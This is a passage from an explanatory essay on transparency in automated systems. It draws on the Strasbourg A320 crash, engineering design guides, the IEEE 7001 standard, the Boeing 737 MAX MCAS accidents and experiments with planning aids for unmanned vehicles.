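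A display should also show what comes next, so that users know what to expect and can tell when it doesn't happen. A side view of the approach would have done this by showing the projected path running into the mountain. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission recommended studying similar displays, including ones that showed the ground and the safe altitudes.

A display should let users spot abnormal patterns at a glance, without calculating anything. On the A320's vertical speed display, pilots could judge speeds up to 2,000 feet a minute from the angle of the needle, without reading a number. Above that the needle stopped moving, so pilots lost this cue just when the descent became dangerous.

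All three show more than a status light does. The A320 correctly displayed its mode, target and rate of descent, but the crew would still have had to combine these with the planned angle and their ground speed to see that something was wrong. Designers can build such comparisons into the display, but they have to guess which ones will matter, and a display that highlights too many events soon becomes another alarm panel.

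Ground proximity warning systems sound an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Air Inter tested early versions in the 1970s and decided against them, largely because of false alarms, and French rules did not require them. The commission calculated that an alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before the crash. Crews typically needed five or six seconds to react, and stopping the descent would have taken another five to seven, so there was probably enough time. But the commission refused to conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft. At the speed the aircraft was flying, the model available when Air Inter made its decision would have given two false alarms earlier on the same approach, and a crew used to ignoring those might well have ignored the real one.

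### Better training or fewer modes

The 737-300 survey gives some support to the view that the pilots should have known their aircraft better. Of the 104 respondents with no earlier experience of glass cockpits, 54 percent said there were modes and features they didn't understand, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had flown another such aircraft. The difference in surprises was smaller, with 72 percent of the first group reporting them and 42 percent of the second. The second group is very small, but the figures suggest that experience does more to fill gaps in knowledge than to prevent surprises. That would make sense, since a pilot can know what a mode does and still not notice that it has engaged.

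The French commission also recommended more practice in the kind of approach flown at Strasbourg, which Air Inter's crews seldom used, and better training in how pilots work together. It advised airlines not to pair two pilots who were both new to an aircraft. Air Inter had already banned such pairings on the A320 three months after the crash, and generally counted a pilot as new until he had flown it for 300 hours. But the commission did not think any level of training could rule out another lapse in cross-checking, so it asked for changes to the cockpit too.

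Bainbridge had pointed out that training becomes harder to rely on as automation improves, because people forget what they seldom use and those who supervise a very reliable system rarely have to take over. She thought the most successful automation might therefore need the greatest investment in training, which weakens the case for training as the cheap alternative to a better display.

Having fewer modes might have helped more. Some airlines forbade their pilots to use the A320's angle mode instead of teaching them how to use it, so those pilots couldn't forget to switch to it. But the descent rate that gives a 3.3-degree descent depends on the aircraft's ground speed, so pilots who can't select the angle have to work out the rate and adjust it themselves. The ban also might not have prevented the crash if the captain had deliberately chosen rate mode and then dialled the wrong number from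 memory.

The simplest remedy dealt with both possibilities. According to the FAA, a change to the A320's display after the crash added two zeros to the rate of descent, so that "-33" became "-3300". A pilot who glances at the window can hardly mistake that for 3.3 degrees. The change improved only how the aircraft reported its status, so it doesn't help a pilot who doesn't look at the window, but it probably brought more benefit for the effort than any other change the commission asked for.

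Decades of training and redesign have not got rid of mode confusion. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by a working group of US regulators and industry representatives, found that pilots were still making such errors. In the essay *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, writes that aviation continues to struggle with automation surprises. The essay gives no figures for how common they are, so it's hard to tell from this whether they have become rarer.

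Barshi wants displays to show the current state, any change that is about to happen, and any reason why an expected change can't happen. The last matters because a mode can also cause trouble by not changing. When a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, the Boeing 747 was far off course, probably in part because its autopilot had never switched from heading mode to navigation mode and the pilots had not realised this.

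Where better design is lacking, Barshi recommends good training and "proper paranoia", a constant readiness for the automation to do something unexpected. This is sensible advice for pilots who have to use today's displays, but it is hard to follow when the automation nearly always works. Bainbridge noted that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens.

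## How design guides turned transparency into reports of status

Christoffersen and Woods wanted displays that showed users what was changing and what was coming next. Before engineers can build such displays, someone has to turn that goal into requirements. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) tried to do this for robots that work alongside people. They thought existing models of teamwork, which listed features such as clear roles and effective communication, gave engineers too little practical guidance.

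They began with how people and robots depend on each other. A robot that can't open a door needs somebody to open it. Other help is optional, such as mentioning that you are running late or that it has started to rain. In their experience, good teams often differ from great ones in how well they handle the optional help.

To cooperate like this, a robot and a person each have to be observable, predictable and directable. Johnson and colleagues define observability as letting others see "pertinent aspects of one's status" and "one's knowledge of the team, task, and environment". Predictability means acting consistently enough that others can rely on it when they plan their own actions. Directability means being able to direct others and take direction from them, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

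The definition of observability lists status first, but knowledge matters as much. One example is a robot that fetches a can of soda. Its status would include its position and remaining battery, and its knowledge would include the locations it has stored for the refrigerator and the soda. Someone who had just moved the soda could see from the robot's knowledge that it was heading for the wrong place, even though its position and battery level looked normal.

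The definition has no obvious place for reasons. In a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), scientists working with a robot in a desert had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a problem of predictability. That's partly right, since knowing why a robot turned left helps you guess what it will do next time. But you might also want the reason to judge whether turning left was a mistake, and predictability doesn't cover that.

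They also warned designers against sharing as much as possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. To find out how much is enough, the designer fills in a table that breaks the task into steps and uses colours to show who can do each step and who could help. If a robot doesn't always recognise a coffee mug and a person could help it, the table shows that dependency. The designer then has to decide what the person needs to see to help, which could easily include more than the robot's status.

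### The MITRE guide

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) addressed engineers more directly in their *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. They wrote it mostly at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, because they thought developers rarely used researchers' published advice. They searched the literature in 2016 and 2017, sorted what they found into ten themes, and wrote requirements for each theme in the language of engineering contracts, with sentences that begin "The automation/autonomy shall".

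Two of the themes divide transparency into present and future. Observability is "transparency into what an automated partner is doing relative to task progress", and predictability is transparency about the partner's future intentions, states and activities. McDermott and colleagues add that an observable system also gives people insight into the information and calculations behind its recommendations, which the definition alone does not suggest.

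Their 14 requirements for observability are broader still, and fall under three headings:

- **Reliability.** The system has to give continuing feedback on how reliable it is and what affects this, explain its errors, and report its past performance in particular contexts.
- **Current activity.** It has to show its goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties and responsibilities. It also has to give enough context for people to understand its reasoning, and show intermediate results in a form they can follow.
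- **Intentions.** Besides its status and intentions, it has to communicate what it can do in different situations, what it expects to happen and how uncertain those projections are.

Only about four of the 14 concern status alone. One of these is to notify the operator when the level of automation changes. Others repeat Lee and See's earlier recommendations, including showing past performance and intermediate results.

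One of the guide's examples is a system that has trouble picking out targets against blue-grey water. McDermott and colleagues want people to learn about this weakness when they start using the system. A display that read "searching, 60 percent complete" could be accurate, but an operator couldn't tell from it that the system had probably missed targets in the area it had already searched.

The people McDermott and colleagues interviewed about a planning tool for army battalions also wanted more than status. One asked whether the tool's analysis of time and distance allowed for units travelling across country instead of by road. The researchers use this question to illustrate observability, although it is about how the tool makes its calculation rather than its progress. In their questionnaire, users rate a system's observability as high, medium or low. The example given is a navigation app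 that tells a driver it is changing the route and includes the reason, an accident ahead.

However, engineers can easily follow the guide and end up with requirements for status alone. Many of the guide's requirements are lists, but engineers usually want each requirement to be a single statement they can check. McDermott and colleagues therefore tell engineers to choose the items that apply to their system and write a separate requirement for each. An engineer could choose "status" and "progress" from the seven items listed under current activity, leave out "processes" and "difficulties", and still have followed the instructions.

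This freedom made sense because the guide covers systems from autonomous vehicles to digital assistants, and no single system needs all of its guidance. McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to interview at least three to five experts in each role before choosing. How well these interviews work depends on whether the experts think to ask about reasons and limits, as the army planner did.

### What the software kept

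*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) built two of the guide's themes into a programming framework. Its agents are programs that act on their own. They have beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the goals they are currently working on. The language the framework was based on discarded an intention once the agent could take it no further, whether the intention had succeeded or failed. Archibald and colleagues added the labels pending, active, success and failure so that a person could tell the difference.

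They also added an estimate of progress. The program counts the task as one step, the choice of plan as another, and each action as one more, so a plan with two actions has four steps and a plan with three has five. An agent that has reached the first action of the shorter plan is on step three of four, or 75 percent. If that action fails and the agent switches to the longer plan for the same task, it is on step two of five, and its progress drops to 40 percent.

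Someone watching the number fall would know that something had gone wrong, but not what. The number is also a poor guide to how much time is left. Archibald and colleagues wanted to help a person judge how long a drone would need to finish a survey. But actions take different lengths of time, as they acknowledge, so a drone at 75 percent might have a minute left or an hour.

They tested the framework on a simulated drone that retrieves objects. The drone returns to base if a sensor fails, and if the engine fails, it lands and sends its position to a human teammate. They used model checking, in which a computer examines every state a system can reach, on a model with only 44 states. They proved that a task under way never carries the label "pending", a completed task always ends in "success", and a blocked task always ends in "failure". They also proved that whenever the drone records that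 it has parked after an engine failure, it goes on to adopt the task of sending its position.

These proofs concern the drone's internal record of its situation. The drone counts as having reached its destination when that record places it there, so if its position sensor had an undetected fault, the software could work correctly and still register success in the wrong field. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness.

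Archibald and colleagues started from a definition in a draft engineering standard, IEEE P7001, under which transparent information has to be relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour. They then limited themselves to showing what an agent is doing and flagging important events. In their conclusion, they acknowledged that transparency includes more than this, and that the reason for a decision is sometimes more important than an estimate of progress.

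Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) kept more of the guide in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, adopting eight of MITRE's ten themes. Their system, Drone Response, sends several drones to help emergency crews with work such as finding a drowning person. Their summary table shortens observability to "visibility of the task progress" of the machine, along with the actions of the people. Later in the paper, they define observability much more broadly, to include the machine's goals, its reasons for adapting and the constraints it faces.

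The transparency features mostly show the drones' status. Maps show each drone's location and condition. A diagram shows the tasks the drones can perform, and a coloured token for each drone marks its current task. In the example, the green drone is on standby, the red and orange drones are searching, the purple drone is doing surveillance, and the blue drone has detected a victim.

When a drone changes its behaviour, Drone Response also explains why, using a sentence template filled in with the event, the drone's response and the rationale. For example, if a drone descends eight metres in mist, the system can give limited visibility as the reason. But Cleland-Huang and colleagues class these explanations, along with alerts, as "augmented cognition", which they treat as separate from transparency.

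| Listed under observability in the MITRE guide | Archibald and colleagues | Cleland-Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Status and progress | Four labels and a percentage | Maps and task diagram, under transparency |
| Reasons | Left for future work | Sentence templates, under augmented cognition |
| Reliability | Absent | Trust indicators, under coordination |
| Future activity | Absent | Plans shared with people, under transparency |

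The categories could matter to an engineer who has to make another system transparent and copies only the part of Drone Response labeled "transparency", though they make little difference to a rescuer who has the whole system.

### Whether status is simply easier

Design guides may have narrowed transparency to status because a system's status is easier to specify, compute and verify than the reasons for its actions. This is an inference from how the systems work, and the evidence for it is mixed.

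The MITRE guide supports the part about specification. An engineer can check a requirement to display status by looking at the screen, but a requirement that people understand the system's reasoning is harder to check because it has to be tested with people.

The 2021 framework supports the parts about computing and verification. Archibald and colleagues describe earlier measures of progress that included the resources a task consumed and the effects it achieved. Those measures require knowledge about each kind of task that can be hard to obtain, whereas counting steps requires only the program. A computer can also prove that a label is correct without anyone deciding what a good explanation would be.

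But giving reasons would have taken little extra work in both of these systems. The 2021 program lists each of the drone's plans beside the condition that triggers it, so the code already contains the explanation "returning to base because a sensor failed". The templates in Drone Response likewise use information that the drone has when it changes its behaviour. Verification can also cover decisions as well as status. Archibald and colleagues cite work by Bremner and colleagues (2019), who formally checked that robots' decisions obeyed ethical rules and proposed a recorder to log the beliefs and plans involved.

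Difficulty is a better explanation for systems that learn, because their reasons may not exist in a form that a template could use. One such system is the computer vision that Drone Response uses to look for victims. For each person it detects, it calculates one score for how likely the identification is to be right and another for how far image noise or unfamiliar conditions make it unreliable. If the scores are too low, the drone prompts a human to look at the video. The human can use the scores to judge how far to trust the detection, but not to learn what in the image led to it.

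The purpose of the display probably matters too. In the scenario that Archibald and colleagues describe, a person and a drone survey a site together, and the person can't analyse an area until the drone has finished with it. The statuses "active" and "success" are enough for the person to know when to start, but someone who had to decide whether the drone had surveyed the area properly would need more information. Much of this work grew out of research on teamwork, in which people keep each other informed so that they can coordinate. That origin may have led designers to favour status over reasons, regardless of how hard reasons were to provide.

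Summarising may also have caused some of the narrowing by accident. The 2022 table repeats the phrase "task progress" from the first sentence of MITRE's definition but omits the calculations and information sources that MITRE mentions two sentences later.

### A standard that asks for reasons

In December 2021, the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a checkable standard that requires systems to give reasons for their behavior. This is evidence that status isn't the only thing that is easy to check. The standard, IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is based on the principle that people should always be able to understand "why and how the system behaved the way it did".

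*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the draft that became this standard. It has separate scales, each from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The user levels below follow the wording in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), and the investigator levels come from the draft's version for robots.

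| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system works | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest activity | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | An explanation of the activity in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
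| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

For users, the scale goes from manuals and training straight to explanations, without a level for a simple status display. In the draft, level 3 was a function that answered "why did you just do that?", and level 4 was one that answered "what would you do if…?". Winfield and colleagues thought both went beyond the robotics of the time, and the drafters chose them partly to push designers further.

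The scale for investigators separates status from reasons more clearly. After the Strasbourg crash, a level 2 log, which includes user commands, would have settled which mode and value the captain had selected, but not whether he had done so intentionally. Level 4 is for machines that make their own decisions. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars whose recorders could show investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

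The standard is testable because each level describes a feature that a system either has or lacks. Checking for a feature is a much weaker test than the proofs for the 2021 drone, because an assessor can confirm that a care robot has a "why" function without establishing that its answers help anyone. The standard's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, which rules out false or deceptive answers. Even so, some of its drafters worried that letting a system interpret its own behaviour could introduce errors or bias that a plain log would not contain. Their concern is one of the better arguments for reporting status and leaving the interpretation to people.

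A system can also easily comply with the standard while explaining very little. It needs to reach only level 1 for one of the five groups, so a robot with a suitable manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to call a system simply "compliant" and want its makers to report its level for every group.

To find out what the draft standard's intended readers thought of it, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design, build or manage automated systems and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered the relevant questions, 30 agreed that transparency for users was important and 23 thought it was difficult to design. Few expected to follow the standard. Ten said they were likely to provide interactive training material, ten an explanation of the system's latest activity, and 14 an explanation for a given situation.

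Training material should have been more popular if explanations were unpopular mainly because they are hard to build. The designers also found it hard to check whether they had met the simplest level. One interviewee, a software engineer with 30 years' experience, said he couldn't tell whether he had provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were and what they needed. Others wanted to know how detailed an explanation had to be. They also mentioned obstacles unrelated to the type of information, including a lack of resources and incentives.

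These interviews are only a weak test of the inference about ease. The sample was small and came largely from technology companies, the interviews concerned content moderation and credit scoring, and the levels the designers judged did not include a status display for comparison. Still, together with the two drone systems, the interviews suggest that ease explains the crude measure of progress in the 2021 framework better than it explains the missing reasons.

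Winfield and colleagues accept that reporting status is sometimes enough. In their example, a company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals plans to give users a manual and an interactive guide, but no function for answering questions, because the robot has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. They think it valuable that the company has to justify leaving out the higher levels of transparency. The justification takes one sentence for a vacuum cleaner, but would be much harder to write for a drone that changes its own altitude and decides which shapes in the water are people.

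## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation designed to go unnoticed

The new Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push down the plane's nose. In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company remove the software from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it. The FAA agreed.

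Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The software had a central part in both crashes, which killed 346 people in all. (Skraaning and colleagues give the total as 364 in their analysis of the case, apparently by swapping two digits.) Much of the evidence about the design comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

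### What MCAS did

Boeing wanted to give the 737 larger, more efficient engines. The aircraft sits too low for them to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, engine thrust now tended to push it higher still. In one test manoeuvre, the control column's resistance also slackened as pilots pulled back, although FAA rules require it to change smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that these didn't solve the problem, and turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

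MCAS responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX has a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time, switching sides from flight to flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

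1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle passed a threshold, which depended on the aircraft's speed, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.
3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

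The fourth step makes sense when the aircraft really is close to a stall. But if the sensor gives a falsely high reading, the pilot can't bring the reading down, and each correction only starts another five-second wait.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only at high speeds and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. After test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, the company extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Senior managers approved the change on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Forkner emailed the FAA, assuring it that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether he knew about the change.

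### What the crews saw

The pilots had some signs of what MCAS was doing. A wheel in the cockpit turns whenever the stabiliser moves, and when MCAS moved it, the nose also dropped and the control column got heavier. So Skraaning and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that pilots had no way to infer its activation. But the pilots couldn't see which system had moved the stabiliser. An older function, speed trim, also moves it automatically, and the Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake one for the other.

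Boeing assumed that pilots would notice these signs, treat any unwanted movement as a runaway stabiliser (a fault they already knew), and respond within four seconds. The remedy includes cutting power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Transportation Committee found no indication that anyone had told the FAA about it.

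The NTSB found another weakness in Boeing's simulator tests, which reproduced the stabiliser's uncommanded movement but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the tests therefore had one problem to diagnose, while the airline crews had several at once.

The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted the aircraft with a left sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. On the next flight, the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

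A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day and got the same alarms. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They reversed the movement, but MCAS acted again five seconds later. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly at the end.

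On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS acted twice, and the crew then cut power to the stabiliser motor, as they should have. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling back on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight data recorder registered two brief electric corrections, which suggests someone had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived.

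### Seeing-through design or cheaper training

Skraaning and colleagues interpret MCAS as seeing-through design, which lets users look past the automation to their task. They say Boeing wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot to intervene, so the company let it run silently in the background. They take the removal of MCAS from the manual as evidence that this was deliberate. Forkner's email supports their interpretation, since he used "transparent" in the seeing-through sense.

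The House Transportation Committee's documents also show a commercial motive. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. The record of a 2013 discussion among employees begins with the complaint that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might have "greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim.

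Boeing denied hiding anything. It pointed out that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA and customers about MCAS, sometimes calling it new. A 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines included two slides on the system. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told Congress that Boeing wanted to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

It is reasonable to leave a light off a crowded panel to avoid distracting pilots. That is a much weaker reason for leaving a description of MCAS out of the manual, because pilots read manuals on the ground. Seeing-through therefore describes what the pilots experienced better than it explains why Boeing chose it.

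### Three kinds of information that might have helped

Nobody can repeat the two flights with a different cockpit or better-informed crews, so any view of what would have saved them is a guess based on the recorded events.

In 2012, Boeing considered a light that would show when MCAS had failed to activate, but then dropped it. It never planned a light to show that MCAS was active. On both flights that crashed, MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, so the failure light would presumably have stayed dark, although its presence on the panel would at least have told pilots that MCAS existed.

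An "active" light would have identified the system moving the stabiliser, which would have helped a crew who suspected speed trim. It might also have misled them. The shaking column was already warning of a stall, and a light showing that the anti-stall software had engaged would have seemed to confirm that warning, even though both signals would have come from the same faulty sensor.

**An alert that the sensors disagreed** would have cast doubt on the stall warning. Boeing had designed such an alert and meant it to appear on every 737 MAX when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The sensors on the Lion Air aircraft differed by about 20 degrees throughout the flight, so a working alert would probably have come on before MCAS first acted.

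The alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. In 2015 Boeing's supplier fixed a separate fault in a way that tied the alert to an optional display, which fewer than 20 percent of customers' aircraft had. Boeing tested the fix but missed this side effect. It discovered the problem in August 2017, decided to put off the repair until 2020, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the alert did not work on about 200 aircraft. Lion Air's manual still described it as working, so a pilot who trusted the manual could have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the sensors agreed.

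Boeing argued that the alert was not necessary for safety because it did not require any particular action. Boeing has a point, since the crews already had several alerts and this one would not have shown which sensor was wrong or linked it to the stabiliser. The alert might have been more useful on the ground. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer, but a sensor alert would have pointed much more directly to the part that mechanics had just replaced.

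**Knowing what MCAS was for and when it acted** seems the most useful of the three, and would also have made either of the other two easier to interpret. A crew who knew that MCAS acted only with the flaps retracted might have understood why the trouble stopped when they extended the flaps, and left them extended. Knowing that it relied on one sensor would have given them a reason to connect the stall warning with the falling nose.

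The second crash is a reason for caution about how much explaining MCAS to pilots would have helped. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual describing the effects of a faulty sensor and telling pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Boeing sent operators a message about MCAS itself on 10 November 2018. Four months later, the Ethiopian Airlines crew found the right switches, but only after the aircraft was badly out of balance. The message went to operators, so we can't tell from it what these two pilots had learned. Still, knowing about MCAS could not have given them more time, and the stall warning and other alerts competed for their attention.

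### What a display would not have fixed

The accidents also had causes that better information about MCAS would not have fixed. The Independent reported that the faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a second-hand part from a Florida supplier that had not tested it properly. The mechanics who installed it also missed the fault.

The captain of the earlier flight did not record the continuous stall warning or the use of the runaway stabiliser procedure in the maintenance log. According to the final accident report, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this made it harder for the mechanics and the next crew to respond. The investigators also found weaknesses in the accident crew's manual flying, checklist use and communication, which instructors had already noticed in training.

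The design left little room for mistakes. In a simulator, the Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two MCAS movements that the pilot did not counter. By then, even a pilot who understood the problem perfectly could still have been unable to pull out of the dive with the column alone.

### The changes after the crashes

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide in March 2019. Boeing announced that year that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. The company also promised to cover MCAS in manuals and training. The Indonesian investigators asked for a working sensor alert as well. They wanted Boeing to design for "a larger population of flight-rated pilots", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds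 Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

In November 2020 the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again. It required airlines to install the new MCAS software and a working sensor alert, and pilots to train for the changes in a simulator.

The rules on cockpit alerts have been harder to settle. US rules already required alerts to help crews identify a problem and decide what to do, and to be easy to understand even when several came on at once. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to test whether pilots could understand the alerts and decide what to do, and wanted aircraft to have diagnostic tools that directed crews to the most urgent action.

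In December 2020, Congress passed a law that would bar the FAA from approving new airliner designs after December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that helped crews set priorities. In 2022, it exempted designs already awaiting approval, including the last two versions of the MAX. In exchange, it required Boeing to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings across the MAX family. As of 2026, the MAX therefore still has an older style of alerting than the law requires for new designs.

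### When automation can stay silent

Skraaning and colleagues regard the MAX as a warning about seeing-through design rather than a refutation of it. Their counterexample is electronic stability control in cars, which saves lives. The system compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring the car back to the path the driver is steering. The driver has no time to read an explanation during a skid and doesn't need one.

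Even stability control has a dashboard lamp that lights up when the system has failed, and in many cars the same lamp flashes while the system is working. Bainbridge described how automation can hide trouble by correcting for it. The flashing helps with this problem by alerting the driver that the road is slippery. But drivers can ignore the lamp during the skid and still be safe.

The comparison suggests some conditions for not telling operators what automation is doing. A single faulty reading should not be able to make the automation act dangerously. If it does act wrongly, the operator should be able to overcome it with the ordinary controls, without first working out what has gone wrong. Its mistakes should also be small enough, or follow one another rarely enough, that they don't add up.

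Boeing had already built a version of MCAS that came much closer to meeting these conditions, for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. The House Transportation Committee's account of the tanker and Boeing's account of the redesign allow a comparison:

| Condition | 737 MAX before the crashes | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against one bad sensor | None | At least two sensors | Both sensors must agree |
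| Ordinary controls overcome it | Trim switches did, for five seconds | Pulling back turns it off | The control column can override it |
| Mistakes don't add up | Could act repeatedly | One movement per activation | One activation for a false reading |

The original version of MCAS on the 737 MAX fails every test. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The next year, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on either flight.

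A designer following the seeing-through principle would have had to settle those questions before removing MCAS from the manual, because pilots can safely ignore a system only if they will never have to counteract it. Skraaning and colleagues wonder whether a silent MCAS might have been acceptable with several sensors in agreement, better maintenance and a less confusing cockpit. They also want designers to test such choices with people at the controls in realistic conditions. Boeing did test MCAS with pilots in simulators, but left out the alarms that made the real flights confusing.

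## Decision aids that add reasons to status: unmanned vehicles and ships

Unlike accident investigators, researchers can give many people the same decision and vary how much each person sees of a machine's workings. They have often studied decision aids, which are programs that recommend a plan for a person to accept or reject. People in these experiments usually decide better when the aid gives reasons as well as a plan. It is less clear how much better they decide and which part of the extra information helps.

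### One planner at three levels

Many of the experiments use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

The levels are easiest to understand from a screen. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes an experimental planner for a person in charge of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission it recommends which vehicles to send, and researchers can switch parts of the display on and off:

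- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. At this level the planner showed only the basic plan, such as searching one sector for a friendly boat.
- Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. A text box explained how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had affected the recommendation. A graphic called a sprocket showed the same factors as wedges of different sizes and colours.
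- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are. The planner made a wedge or a vehicle's icon see-through where it was unsure, and added a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Level 1 is roughly status plus the agent's proposed next action. In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, because people can't predict what they haven't understood. Chen and colleagues did not think transparency had to work this way. They suggested that someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. A person with ten seconds to decide whether to send a boat into fog may care more about the boat's chance of arriving than about why the planner recommended it over a drone.

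Lyons (2013) had proposed a broader model for robots, which Bhaskara also describes. Half of it resembles SAT, covering the robot's purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyses information, and what it perceives around it. For example, a robot might combine satellite images with readings from ground sensors to find places that need emergency help. If someone tampers with the sensors, an operator who knows how the robot reaches its conclusions can tell that those conclusions are no longer reliable and take over.

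The other half of Lyons's model concerns the machine's information about the person. The robot and the operator should have the same information about who is responsible for each task. The robot should also detect and report when the operator is tired, distressed or overloaded, so that it can recommend taking on more of the work, or take control if safety requires it. The 2014 version of SAT by Chen and colleagues has no equivalent. This omission could matter, because a machine that takes over when it classifies its operator as tired, without showing the reason, would surprise the operator in the same way as an autopilot that changes mode without a command.

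Researchers have done little to test this half of the model. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022, only one used Lyons's model. That study's display, for a self-driving car, gave information only about the car: when the automatic mode was available, what the car was doing and why, and what it had perceived.

### An early test

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the planner with participants who had to defend a military base using vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Participants also received intelligence messages, only some of them relevant, and had to consider the commander's intentions.

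Every participant completed eight missions with each of the three versions of the screen. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of information from outside the planner, such as the commander's intentions. Participants could therefore go wrong by rejecting a good plan or accepting a bad one, and Mercado and colleagues measured both errors.

| Screen | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
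|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The National Academies committee reports these results as gains of 11 and 12 percent from adding reasons, and a further 2 and 14 percent from adding uncertainty. The 2 and 14 are percentage points, since the actual rates Bhaskara gives for the two fuller screens differ by those amounts. If the 11 and 12 are also points, subtracting them gives the rates for the plan-only screen.

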